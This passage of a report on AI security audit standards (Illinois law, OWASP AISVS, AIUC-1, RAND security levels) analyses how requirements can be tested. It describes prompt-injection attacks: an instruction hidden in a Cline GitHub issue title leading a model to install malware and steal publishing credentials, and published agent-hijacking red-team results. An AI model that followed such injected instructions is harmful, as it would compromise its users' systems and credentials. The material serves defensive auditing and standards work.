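| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months by default | Another reasonable schedule, if it notifies the state in writing |

The audit duty doesn't cover whistleblower protection or the 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident, because both are in other sections. The auditor would still look at the developer's response to incidents to the extent that the framework has to describe it.

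The developer's wording determines much of the audit. Suppose a developer writes that two people must approve every transfer of model weights outside a secure network. The auditor can compare the transfer records with the approvals and report any transfer that had only one. If another developer writes that it "applies strong safeguards informed by industry practice", almost any evidence would fit. The more exact developer also takes a greater legal risk, because failing to follow its own framework can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

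A very vague framework might be unlawful, because the developer has to describe "how" it approaches each topic. The first of the ten topics is how the framework incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, so a developer could borrow exact requirements from a published catalogue. But the legislature didn't name a catalogue or set a minimum level of protection. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and could criticise weak ones. However, the required verdict is on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, not on whether its thresholds are low enough to keep people safe.

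The Illinois legislature has protected the auditor's independence more thoroughly than the content of the framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted documents and must explain its method, the kinds of information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Illinois also requires more of the result to be public than SOC 2 does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which outsiders can read alongside the framework. The developer may redact whatever it must to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, so outsiders may be able to compare two developers' risk thresholds, but probably not how well they protect their model weights.

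## Testable statements in the OWASP AI Security Verification Standard

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* leaves a company less freedom than SOC 2 does. OWASP is a non-profit known for its work on web application security, and its standard reached version 1.0 in 2026. The standard has 12 chapters and 191 requirements. Each requirement begins with "Verify that" and makes a statement about the system that a tester should be able to find true or false. OWASP also gives each requirement one of three assurance levels, so that a company with a riskier system has to meet more requirements.

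The chapters cover subjects including training data, input, access, agents, resistance to attack and monitoring. One is about the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools and data. OWASP leaves out governance because it thinks NIST's AI risk framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and guides to the EU's AI Act already cover it well. It also leaves out risk assessment methods and product recommendations.

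### What counts as verifiable

OWASP explained its drafting rules in the preface to a March 2026 working draft of the standard. Testers must be able to confirm each requirement objectively "through testing, inspection, or audit", which excludes subjective advice and aspirations. Each requirement must also reduce an identified security, privacy or safety risk and concern the AI itself, meaning the data, model, pipeline, agent or inference (running a trained model). Ordinary web security, such as protection against malicious database queries, stays in an older OWASP standard that companies should apply alongside this one. The AI Controls Matrix is longer because it includes these ordinary controls.

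Starting a requirement with "Verify that" doesn't by itself make it testable. An April 2026 draft of the agent chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, has 45 requirements, and several depend on judgement. Tools need permissions "appropriate to the tool's function", logs need "sufficient context", and monitoring has to detect "unsafe emergent behavior" among groups of agents. None of the requirements sets a time limit, a sample size or a pass mark. The only figure is the version number in TLS 1.3, which OWASP gives as an example of a suitable encryption protocol.

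Leaving out governance also makes some tests less useful. The April draft requires the software that runs an agent to block privileged or irreversible actions, such as financial transfers and destructive deletions, until a person approves them. But it left the policy on which decisions count as high-risk to a separate chapter, C14, and version 1.0 has only 12 chapters. Suppose a shop's list of high-risk actions omits price changes, so its agent can make them without approval. An auditor can easily confirm that the block works for every action on the list, but may need a risk assessment made under another standard to object to the omission.

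### Four requirements as tests

The table shows how an auditor might test four requirements, one each on training data, input, agents and monitoring. The requirements come from the March and April drafts, so OWASP may have changed their wording or numbers in version 1.0.

| Requirement and draft number | Test | Evidence | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes protect the integrity of training data (1.2.4) | Recompute the hash of the files that the last training run read, and compare it with the one on record | The files, the training log and the dated record of the hash | A difference that no approved change explains, or a hash that the company first recorded after training |
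| A ruleset or service detects prompt injection (2.1.1) | Send known injections through every channel, including documents, images and the results of tools | The messages, the detector's alerts and its settings | A channel that bypasses the detector, or more missed attacks than the parties agreed to allow |
| An approval covers only the exact action that the person saw (9.2.3) | Approve a payment of €100, then change it to €10,000 before the agent carries it out | The approval, the altered request and the payment system's log | The altered payment goes through |
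| Logs record metadata but, by default, not the text of prompts and answers (13.1.1) | Send a prompt with an invented phrase, find its log entry, then search the log for the phrase | The entry, the logging settings and the search results | No entry, missing metadata, or the phrase in the log |

The payment test is the best of these because a single attempt can show a failure and two auditors are unlikely to disagree about the result. OWASP requires the system to tie the approval cryptographically to the action's details, for instance with a digital signature over the recipient and amount that becomes invalid if either changes. An auditor who only read the design documents would miss a system that creates the signature but never checks it.

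The requirement on prompt injection is much less decisive. In *付録 D*, the March draft's appendix of all controls, OWASP warns that companies often check text but ignore images and audio, rely on pattern matching alone, or let tool results back into an agent's input without checking them. These warnings help an auditor choose test cases, but they set no limit on how many attacks a detector may miss, so auditors can reach different verdicts, as they can under ETSI's provision on adversarial attacks. The AIUC-1 certification scheme makes more use of measured attack resistance.

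The logging requirement in the March draft of the chapter *C13 Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection* excludes the content of prompts and answers from logs by default, but the appendix summarises it as "Prompt and response logging with metadata". An auditor who worked from the summary could fail a company for not logging content that the requirement excludes. OWASP also introduces its ten kinds of metadata with "e.g.", so it is unclear which are compulsory.

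One of those ten, a hash of the input, partly makes up for the missing text. An investigator who suspects that a particular email hijacked an agent can compute the email's hash and look for it in the log, provided the system hashed the email separately and nothing in it has changed. But the investigator can't use the hash to find out what an unknown attacker wrote.

### The Research Wiki

OWASP's companion Research Wiki covers all 191 requirements on 60 pages. For each requirement, it lists the attacks and real incidents that the control defends against, then the audit steps, tools and evidence to collect. A "Gaps & Notes" column rates how mature the available tools are and describes open research questions and practical difficulties.

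Few of the other catalogues state as openly that the tools for checking a requirement may not be good enough yet. The ratings matter most for requirements such as injection detection. If the wiki rates the scanners for an attack as immature, a clean scan is weak evidence, and the auditor should try manual attacks too and explain in the report what the scanner can't find. A rating matters much less for the payment test because the auditor can see the result directly.

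OWASP describes the wiki as context beyond the text of the requirement, so it is no more binding than ETSI's guide or NIST's discussion text. A customer who writes the wiki's steps into a contract should include the date of the pages, since the wiki can change between audits.

### The credential that rotates every ten years

A requirement can be easy to test and still demand too little. In version 1.0, C9.4.3 reads, in full, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." These credentials are the keys, certificates or tokens an agent uses to prove its identity to other software. Rotating a credential means replacing it and disabling the old one, so that a stolen copy stops working.

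A company can meet C9.4.3 with a ten-year schedule. If it issued the credentials last spring, the auditor will have nothing to check for almost ten years. NIST's organisation-defined parameters have the same weakness.

If a theft is equally likely on any day, the thief can use the credential for half the interval on average, which here is five years. Most thieves need far less time. The blog post *The first real standard for AI security* (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, that the researcher Adnan Khan demonstrated in February 2026. An attacker could open an issue on Cline's GitHub page with an instruction hidden in the title. The model reading the title would install a malicious package, which would tamper with stored files in Cline's automated build system and steal the credentials for publishing the product. The attacker could then send malicious code to Cline's users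 almost at once.

A drafter could start by adding a maximum interval:

*Verify that the organisation replaces every agent credential at least every 90 days and disables the old one.*

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI identity security compliance checklist* gives the example of replacing credentials every 90 days. This cuts the average exposure from five years to 45 days, and an auditor can check it by comparing the date of each credential with today's date. But the rule would wrongly fail some well-designed systems. One system gives an agent a new token for each task and lets it expire after ten minutes. The company never replaces a token, so an auditor who read the rule literally would find no rotation. Another system keeps the agent's key inside a chip from which nobody can copy it, and replacing that key once a year may be safe. An agent at a remote pumping station that engineers can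 update only twice a year would also fail, even if its credential worked only on the local pumps.

Frequent rotation can also disrupt agents that work on long tasks. tianpan.co's *Agent Credential Rotation* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that one coding agent may hold tokens for GitHub, Jira and Slack at once. A conventional web server picks up a new password when it next connects, but an agent in the middle of a task may keep trying the old one. The process still looks healthy and the logs show no crash, but nothing the agent does works. A company might respond by keeping old tokens valid for longer, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

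The drafter could instead require the outcome:

*Verify that every service rejects an agent credential within 15 minutes of a report that someone has stolen it.*

Guidance on agents from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly aims to cut off unauthorised access "within minutes". The auditor can create a test credential, report it stolen, and keep trying it on every service the agent uses. This reveals services that store an old list of valid credentials, which the auditor would not find by reading the rotation schedule.

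This version wrongly fails different systems. The Cloud Security Alliance describes agents whose authorisation any server can verify offline, without looking it up in a registry, so a server may not learn that a credential was stolen until it expires. If credentials expire 20 minutes after issue, the system fails the 15-minute test, although expiry limits the damage even when nobody notices the theft. A plant might also need half an hour to hand control from an agent to human operators, and cutting off the agent sooner could cause an accident.

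The outcome version can also pass a weak system, because the 15 minutes start only when someone reports the theft. A company that never notices thefts could hold the same credentials for ten years and do very well in the test. One requirement could deal with both undetected thefts and short-lived tokens:

*Verify that each agent credential either expires within one hour of issue, or expires within 90 days and stops working everywhere within 15 minutes of a report of theft.*

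The figures are illustrative. The systems with the protected chip, the remote pumps and the slow handover would still need an exception or an alternative measure, but a drafter could limit these to a short list of cases.

OWASP's April draft was closer to this than version 1.0. It required rotation both on a schedule and at signs of compromise, "with rapid revocation and quarantine" after a suspected theft. "Rapid" is vague, so removing that phrase made C9.4.3 easier to test. But the requirement no longer covers what happens after a theft, though OWASP may have moved that duty elsewhere in the standard. OWASP could have set a time limit instead, as the March draft did in its privacy section, which gave a company less than 24 hours to process a withdrawal of consent.

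### What each level adds

OWASP keeps the wording of each requirement fixed and uses assurance levels to vary how many requirements apply. Level 1 is for every AI application, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems, customer-facing AI and systems that handle personal data. OWASP says most production systems should aim for at least this level. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI and other attractive targets.

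Higher levels often make the same protection stricter. In Appendix C of the March draft, which covers AI coding tools, level 1 requires written guidance that forbids putting passwords and other secrets into prompts. Level 2 adds software that removes them automatically. Level 3 adds encryption of the prompts and answers, and limits on how long the company keeps them. A small firm can write the guidance in an afternoon, but a bank may need months to build the protections for levels 2 and 3.

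Suppose a company has three agents. One summarises documents for its staff, one answers customers and issues refunds, and one adjusts the pumps in a city's water supply. By OWASP's descriptions, they belong at levels 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The table shows what the April draft of the agent chapter would require of each.

| System | Requirements in the agent chapter | Examples of what the level adds |
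|---|---|---|
| Internal summariser (level 1) | 12 | Limits on running time and spending, isolated tools, a separate identity for each agent, and human approval of irreversible actions |
| Customer assistant (level 2) | 34 | Approvals that expire and cover one exact action, logs that reveal tampering, a fresh permission check on every call, and passwords kept out of the model's input |
| Water supply (level 3) | 45 | Tests of runaway loops, automatic quarantine of a tool that tries to escape its isolation, credential rotation, and a shutdown of all agents within a set time |

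Some of the 45 wouldn't apply, such as those for groups of agents, if the city has only one agent. The levels also have some awkward consequences. Under the April draft, the customer assistant wouldn't have to rotate its credentials, because rotation was a level 3 requirement. The summariser could have a password in its system prompt (the standing instructions that the company gives the model), because the rule against that started at level 2. If an outsider emails the staff a document containing an injected instruction, the summariser might include the password in its summary. A tool that only staff can use may still read text from strangers, even though internal tools are often less exposed than public ones.

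Readers also can't tell from a level how thoroughly the auditor tested. OWASP's *Some Guidance on the Verification Process*, an older document about web applications, let an application pass at level 1 if an automated tool found none of the flaws it was programmed to detect. The verifier had to explain in the report what the tool checked. That explanation would be just as useful in an AI audit, because one auditor might test the payment approval with a single altered amount and another might try 50 changes to the recipient, currency and timing.

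### Who chooses the level

The organisation chooses its own level. OWASP tells it to base the choice on the system's risk profile, but the standard leaves out risk assessment and gives auditors no method for checking the choice. Organisations have a considerable incentive to choose a low level. In the April draft, a company that classed its customer assistant as a level 1 system would avoid 22 of the 34 agent requirements and could still truthfully report that it met every requirement at its level.

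OWASP's descriptions limit this a little. An auditor can establish in minutes whether a system is "customer-facing", so a public chatbot at level 1 would be hard to defend. "Low-risk" and "high-value" are more open to argument. A drafter could replace them with a scope rule based on facts, such as "Level 2 applies to any system that reads text from outsiders and can use a password or token." This rule would move the summariser in the example to level 2, whatever its owner thought of the risk.

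A large customer can also set the level itself. OWASP suggests using its requirements in procurement, and a bank could write into a contract that its supplier must meet level 2, plus C9.4.3 with a maximum interval of 90 days. A small business that buys a standard chatbot will probably have to accept the supplier's choice, but it can ask which level the supplier chose and why.

### Reviews and real assessments

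Few reactions to AISVS have been published. The most detailed favourable one, Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, comes from LRQA, which has a commercial interest because it sells assurance services. Beard recommends the standard as a way to get evidence that a policy or a management system can't provide. He sees most value in the chapters on agents and the Model Context Protocol, because a compromised agent can change data or trigger a transaction, while a chatbot might only give a wrong answer. He suggests building the requirements into design and testing instead of treating them as an annual checklist.

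Beard calls the standard "a clear, tested set of controls" but reports no assessment of a real system. No such assessment appears to be public, so it is unknown how long a level 2 audit takes, how many of the 191 requirements produce disputes, or whether systems that pass suffer fewer successful attacks. A fairly inexpensive trial would help reduce disputes. Two teams could separately assess the same customer assistant, and OWASP could rewrite the requirements on which their verdicts differed.

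The blog post that describes the Cline attack also critically reviews AISVS, but it dates from 1 April 2026, before OWASP finished version 1.0. It argues that traditional application security assumes programs do what their authors wrote, which is false when words in a text field can redirect a model. This argument supports OWASP's decision to write a separate standard for AI.

### Why the version number belongs in the report

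An auditor who writes "C9.4.3: passed" without naming the version may mislead a later reader, because the numbering has changed between versions. In the April draft, 9.4.3 covered audit logs that reveal tampering, and 9.4.4 covered credential rotation. In version 1.0, C9.4.3 covers credential rotation. The monitoring chapter also moved from C13 in the March draft to C12.

OWASP therefore recommends identifiers that include the version, such as v1.0-C9.4.3. Readers should assume that an identifier without a version refers to the latest text, so a 2026 report that omits versions could appear to make a different claim in 2028 although nobody has edited it. A customer who compares two annual reports could also mistake a renumbered requirement for an improvement in security. The next minor release, 1.01, is in preparation, and OWASP's policy lets minor releases add, remove or materially change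 requirements.

The version number does not always identify the exact wording of a requirement. OWASP's March draft already called itself version 1.0 in its preface, so an auditor who found that page through a search engine could cite a draft requirement as if it were from the final release. OWASP locks the text of each stable release, but its policy allows small fixes without a new version number. It is safest for an auditor to copy the full sentence into the report next to its identifier. This adds one line and lets a reader see that the company only had to "rotate on a defined schedule".

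## Attack tests as audit evidence in AIUC-1

OWASP leaves testers to decide how many attacks to send and how many may succeed. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, makes regular attack tests part of the audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also deals in insurance for AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. According to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, the founders are Rune Kvist, an early employee of Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of the AI safety research organisation METR. They consulted about 250 security and risk managers on the standard.

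The full list of requirements is in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

### Requirements and evidence

AIUC-1 has 51 active requirements in six domains. Six of them call for outside tests at least every three months.

| Domain | Requirements | Subjects of the quarterly outside tests |
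|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | None |
| B. Security | 10 | Resistance to attack, including prompt injection (B001) |
| C. Safety | 12 | Harmful outputs (C010), outputs outside the agent's purpose (C011), other risks that the customer defines (C012) |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Invented facts (D002), tool calls (D004) |
| E. Accountability | 15 | None |
| F. Society | 2 | None |

Each requirement is a broad sentence, and AIUC lists more specific controls under it as "shoulds" and "mays". The "shoulds" appear to be mandatory and the "mays" supplemental. This could confuse readers of ETSI's standard, where "should" marks a recommendation. Under D003, for example, a company should restrict an agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and monitor its tool calls, but human approval for sensitive actions is a "may". Some whole requirements are also optional, such as flagging risky outputs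 for human review (C007).

An agent's capabilities, architecture and setting determine which requirements apply to it. The requirements on tool calls, for example, would presumably apply to an agent that issues refunds but not to a chatbot without tools. These criteria are harder to manipulate than OWASP's assurance levels, because an auditor can check whether an agent has tools. But according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides which product to certify and with which tools and data. A company with a harmless question-answering bot and a riskier refund agent could certify only the bot.

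An anonymous wiki page, ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, sorts the evidence into legal, technical, operational and third-party. A company might submit its customer data policy, the settings that restrict its agent's tools, records of its quarterly access reviews, and outside attack test results. The strength of the evidence varies a lot. For the two requirements on misuse in domain F, the main evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model, so a bank that uses another company's model could submit that company's report. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains.

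### Coding agents in the July 2026 release

AIUC revises the standard about once a quarter. The latest confirmed release is dated 15 July 2026, though an October release may have followed. The requirements in the July release that matter most for coding agents are A008 and B010. They are probably the newest, since they are numbered last in their domains.

A008 covers passwords, access keys and other secrets. A company should detect secrets that users paste into prompts, keep them out of the code the agent writes, and store them securely when the agent needs them to reach another service. An auditor can test much of this in an hour by giving the agent a fake key, asking for a small program that uses it, and searching the generated files for the key.

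If the auditor finds the key in the company's logs, the verdict is less clear. The requirement covers leaks in logs, but the control for keeping secrets out of logs is supplemental (a "may"). One auditor could fail the company under the requirement, while another could pass it because the control is optional.

B010 requires safeguards that "promote secure patterns and prevent known vulnerabilities in generated code". The controls include safe ways to query databases, established login software, and a check that every package the agent recommends exists. An auditor can look up each package. But a company could argue that it "promotes" secure code by telling the model to write it. None of the six outside tests measures how often the generated code is vulnerable. AIUC could add a test in which the agent writes 500 small programs and an independent reviewer counts those with known vulnerabilities.

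### Prompt injection from requirement to certificate

Under requirement B001, a company must have a testing programme that validates the system's resilience to prompt injection and other attacks on the agent. The requirement's title specifies third-party testing. Under its four main controls, the company should classify the attacks it faces, test against them at least quarterly, keep secure records of the methods and outcomes, and assign someone to fix each problem by a deadline that depends on its severity.

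AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an outside firm audits the other controls. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first such auditor, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of a company's policies, processes and operational controls. Schellman describes the tests as thousands of scenarios based on real incidents. According to TecnoAndroid, AI runs and analyses the tests, and people do a final check.

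Suppose a shop wants to certify an agent that answers customers and issues refunds. AIUC makes 1,000 prompt injection attempts, and 12 of them lead to unauthorised refunds. The shop tightens the agent's refund limits and repeats the 12 attacks, which now fail. The auditor reviews the records and the repairs, and AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate.

B001 doesn't determine that decision, because it sets no maximum attack success rate. AIUC may have a pass mark for its own tests, but a customer who reads only the requirement and its controls can't tell whether 12 successes in 1,000 would have been acceptable without the repairs. The only performance figure in the published controls is in E004, on approving system changes. It gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change that needs approval.

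The second test is also weak evidence because it shows only that the shop stopped 12 known attacks. A tester would need to try new attacks to find out whether the agent had become harder to hijack or the shop had blocked only those 12.

A customer should therefore ask for the test report as well as the certificate. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that banks should record the version and configuration tested, the acceptance criteria, the findings and the test's limitations. A customer could reasonably ask a company with an AIUC-1 certificate for the same information.

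Publicity for the scheme has sometimes overstated what a test can show. When the audit software company Fieldguide (2026) announced its certificate in May, Dattani said in the press release that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". In July, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification shouldn't imply a guarantee of safety, and that statement is the better guide for a buyer.

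### What a test without successful attacks shows

AIUC says it put the voice agents of the company ElevenLabs through more than 5,000 simulations, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). Suppose a tester makes 5,000 independent prompt injection attempts on an agent and all of them fail. If the true attack success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^5000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%:

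p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5000) ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06%.

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer. At a success rate of 0.06%, an attacker who makes 100,000 attempts would succeed about 60 times. That might be tolerable if each success produces a silly answer, but not if it produces a €500 refund.

In practice the bound is usually higher, because only some of the simulations test any given risk. AIUC's simulations for ElevenLabs covered all six domains, including invented facts and harmful outputs. If a fifth of 5,000 simulations were prompt injections, the bound for prompt injection would rest on 1,000 simulations and be about 0.3%.

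The attempts may not be independent either. A tester might write 50 scenarios and try 100 variations of each. If the variations of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 50 independent results and the bound is almost 6%. For weaker dependence, statisticians use the formula

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where n is the total number of attempts, m is the number of variations per scenario and r is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.1, the 5,000 attempts are worth about 459, and the bound is 0.65%. A tester can't estimate the correlation from a test in which every attack failed, because there is no variation to measure. It would have to come from earlier tests in which some attacks succeeded.

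Scoring errors also affect the bound. If the AI that analyses the results misses one successful attack in five, a count of zero successful attacks gives a bound of 0.075% instead of 0.06%. Human reviewers would reduce this error only if they also read some of the attempts the AI had marked as failures.

With a pass mark, a good agent can also fail by chance. Suppose a standard requires 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below 0.1%. In a test of 5,000 independent attempts, an agent passes only if at most one attack succeeds. An agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass only about 29% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% about 91%. A drafter who wants to fail fewer good agents has to require more attempts or accept less confidence in the result.

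### Adaptive attackers and changing systems

These bounds hold only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Real attackers look for attacks that work, so even a perfect score on 5,000 known scenarios is weak evidence of how the system will handle an attack that someone develops next month. This is a particular concern when testers base their scenarios on past incidents.

An auditor who tests an agent only with known attacks can greatly underestimate the risk. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported on attempts to hijack agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack that the testers developed succeeded 81% of the time. These rates don't describe current models. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues examined published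 defences and found that attackers who adapted to a defence could defeat most of them.

The US testers also repeated each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to nearly 100%, so some tasks resisted repeated attacks while others failed quickly. An average can hide such differences. If an agent faces 50 attempts on each of 100 tasks, and all the attempts succeed on one task but none succeed on the others, the average success rate is only 1%, but an attacker who finds the vulnerable task will succeed every time.

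A test result also becomes less useful when the company changes the agent. Under AIUC-1, a company decides which changes need formal approval, and these should include switching to another model. It must then test the changed system internally before deploying it. But the outside attack test is only quarterly, so a company that switches models the day after a test could run the new model for almost three months before an independent tester attacks it.

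AIUC gives banks stricter advice. It lists events that should trigger a targeted reassessment, including new threats, near misses, and changes to the model, its instructions, tools, permissions, memory or human oversight. AIUC could put these triggers in B001, and software could start some of the tests automatically, as in ETSI's method for continuous assessment.

Differences between customers cause the same problem as changes over time. AIUC reports that ElevenLabs' platform powers more than three million voice agents for other companies. One agent might only announce opening hours, while another can look up customer accounts. Even a thorough test of the platform can't show that each customer has set up its agent safely. AIUC similarly tells the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificate doesn't by itself show that a bank has configured and controlled the product properly.

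### Writing a requirement based on a test result

A drafter could deal with most of these problems in the requirement itself. For an agent that handles refunds, it might read:

*Before any change to the agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions, and at least every 90 days, an independent tester attacks it on 300 tasks. The tester spends at least 80 hours adapting the attacks and makes up to 25 attempts per task. No attack leads to an unauthorised payment or reveals another customer's data.*

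The figures are illustrative, but each part of the requirement prevents a different disagreement.

| What the drafter must fix | Value in the example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker effort | At least 80 hours of adaptation | One tester reuses an old list of attacks while another develops new ones |
| Attempts per task | Up to 25 | One tester stops after a single failure and another keeps trying |
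| Harm counted | Unauthorised payments and disclosure of another customer's data | A rude answer counts the same as a stolen refund |
| System version | The version about to go into use, with its model, instructions, tools and permissions | The company tests one configuration and deploys another |
| Threshold | No successful attack on any of the 300 tasks | Two auditors reach different verdicts from the same result |
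| Date of retest | Before the next relevant change, or within 90 days | The company keeps using an old result |

If no attack succeeds on any of the 300 tasks, the tester can be 95% confident that attacks with this level of effort would succeed on less than 1% of comparable tasks. This holds only if the 300 tasks are independent and represent what the agent does in practice. The test needs up to 7,500 attempts, fairly close to the scale of AIUC's existing tests. But repeating 80 hours of skilled work for every relevant change would be expensive, so a company that changes its agent's instructions weekly would need a shorter test for small changes.

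The drafter also has to prevent companies from repeating the test until they pass. An agent that is vulnerable on 0.5% of tasks has a 22% chance of passing a single test. If its owner can take the test four times with fresh tasks and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 63%. The requirement should make the tester report every run, and a company that fails should have to explain what it changed before the next run.

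In *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, tairc argues that the harm depends on what each system can read and do, so tests have to count different harms for different systems. For a résumé screener, the harm might be an application whose text changes its own score. The drafter could keep one test procedure and list the harms separately for each type of system. Limits on what an agent can access would still be necessary because they reduce the harm when an injection succeeds.

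### The conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attack tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on certification. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. A demanding test could drive away customers for both the certificate and the insurance. AIUC would also be reluctant to admit that its standard had missed an important risk.

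Zeltser compares the scheme to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The company under audit also chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business, much as they do in SOC 2.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC itself would lose money when certified agents cause losses. This is a serious argument, since an ordinary certifier rarely pays when a certified product fails, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears.

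Suppose AIUC would earn €50,000 from a company whose agent is weak, and certifying the agent would add 3 percentage points to the chance of an insured loss of €2 million. The expected extra loss is €60,000. If AIUC pays all of it, certifying the agent costs more than it earns. If AIUC pays only a tenth and other insurers pay the rest, its expected loss is €6,000, leaving an expected gain of €44,000. These figures are invented and leave out the damage to AIUC's reputation, but they show why a buyer should ask who pays for insured losses.

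In the ElevenLabs case, AIUC said that "leading insurers" were offering the policy based on the test results. Those insurers may bear much of the risk, and AIUC's own share is unknown. Outside insurers could still act as some check on the tests, because they have reason to question any that fail to predict claims. But that could take years, and claims wouldn't reveal harms that the policy excludes or that nobody reports.

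The insurance market could also make certification more important. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that some insurers have introduced "absolute" AI exclusions in certain liability policies. A company that loses cover this way has more reason to seek a certificate that helps it get a separate policy. But AIUC will have competition from another insurer, Cowbell, which plans to offer AI liability cover to small and medium-sized US businesses from January 2027.

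AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create false confidence across many organisations. It could reduce this conflict of interest by letting other accredited firms run the attack tests and by publishing the pass mark. It could also disclose its share of insured losses and, once there are enough claims, how those losses compare with the test results.

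A new partnership might also help. In October 2026 the AICPA, which is responsible for SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. This could fill a gap in SOC 2, which lets management omit controls on what an agent does. If AICPA peer reviews cover the combined work, someone outside AIUC would also check the auditors. But the conflict over the attack tests would remain if AIUC still ran them and decided who passed.

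### Quarterly revision and comparability

A standard for agents needs frequent revision because new tools create new ways to cause harm. AIUC can add a requirement within a quarter, far faster than ETSI can change its standard. But frequent revision doesn't keep every detail current. In its July 2026 release, AIUC still suggests the 2023 edition of NIST's classification of attacks, although NIST published a newer one in March 2025.

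Revising the standard also makes certificates harder to compare. ElevenLabs announced its certificate in February 2026 and Fieldguide in May, both before the July release. A company that passes in August may have met requirements that neither of them had to meet. A buyer comparing AIUC-1 certificates should ask which release each audit used and whether the company has since met any new requirements.

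AIUC handles the numbering better than OWASP did in its drafts. When it merged E007 and E014 into other requirements, it marked the old numbers as retired instead of reusing them. It also publishes a change history, so readers can look up what an older reference meant.

Changes to the attacks are harder to deal with. Suppose an agent's attack success rate rises from 0.2% in April to 2% in July. The agent may have become more vulnerable, or the testers may have found better attacks. A tester could tell which by rerunning the April attacks in July alongside the new ones. If the old attacks still succeed 0.2% of the time and the new ones 4%, the new attacks probably account for most of the rise. The old set becomes less useful as developers learn to block it, so the tester should keep it secret and replace part of it each time.

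AIUC could add new attacks every quarter, or sooner after a serious incident, but change the requirements and the method of calculating results only once a year. Kaplow's point about rules that need frequent rewriting supports this schedule. An urgent new requirement could take effect earlier if the certificate listed it separately. Buyers could then compare certificates from the same year, and testers wouldn't have to keep using attacks that every developer already knows how to stop.

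## Protecting model weights against a named class of attacker

AIUC-1 counts how many attacks succeed, which suits an agent that a tester can attack thousands of times in a week. Counting is less useful for the theft of a frontier model's weights, because a thief needs to succeed only once and may spend years preparing. Drafters can instead name the kind of attacker the company must stop, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence agency.

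### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels. Each level is based on the attackers that a system at that level would probably stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Example of a measure that first appears at this level |
|---|---|---|
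| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Login with a second factor |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff computers |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval of sensitive actions by more than one person |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

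A goal like "stop criminal syndicates" is easy to reuse because it fits a company with one data centre or twenty, and it doesn't go out of date when attackers change their tools. Developers can also switch to a more capable class of attacker as their models become more dangerous.

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its participants include decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is an overlay on NIST's catalogue and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and special hardware. Nevo's *A Sprint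 Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with the same aim.

### Why nobody can test the goal directly

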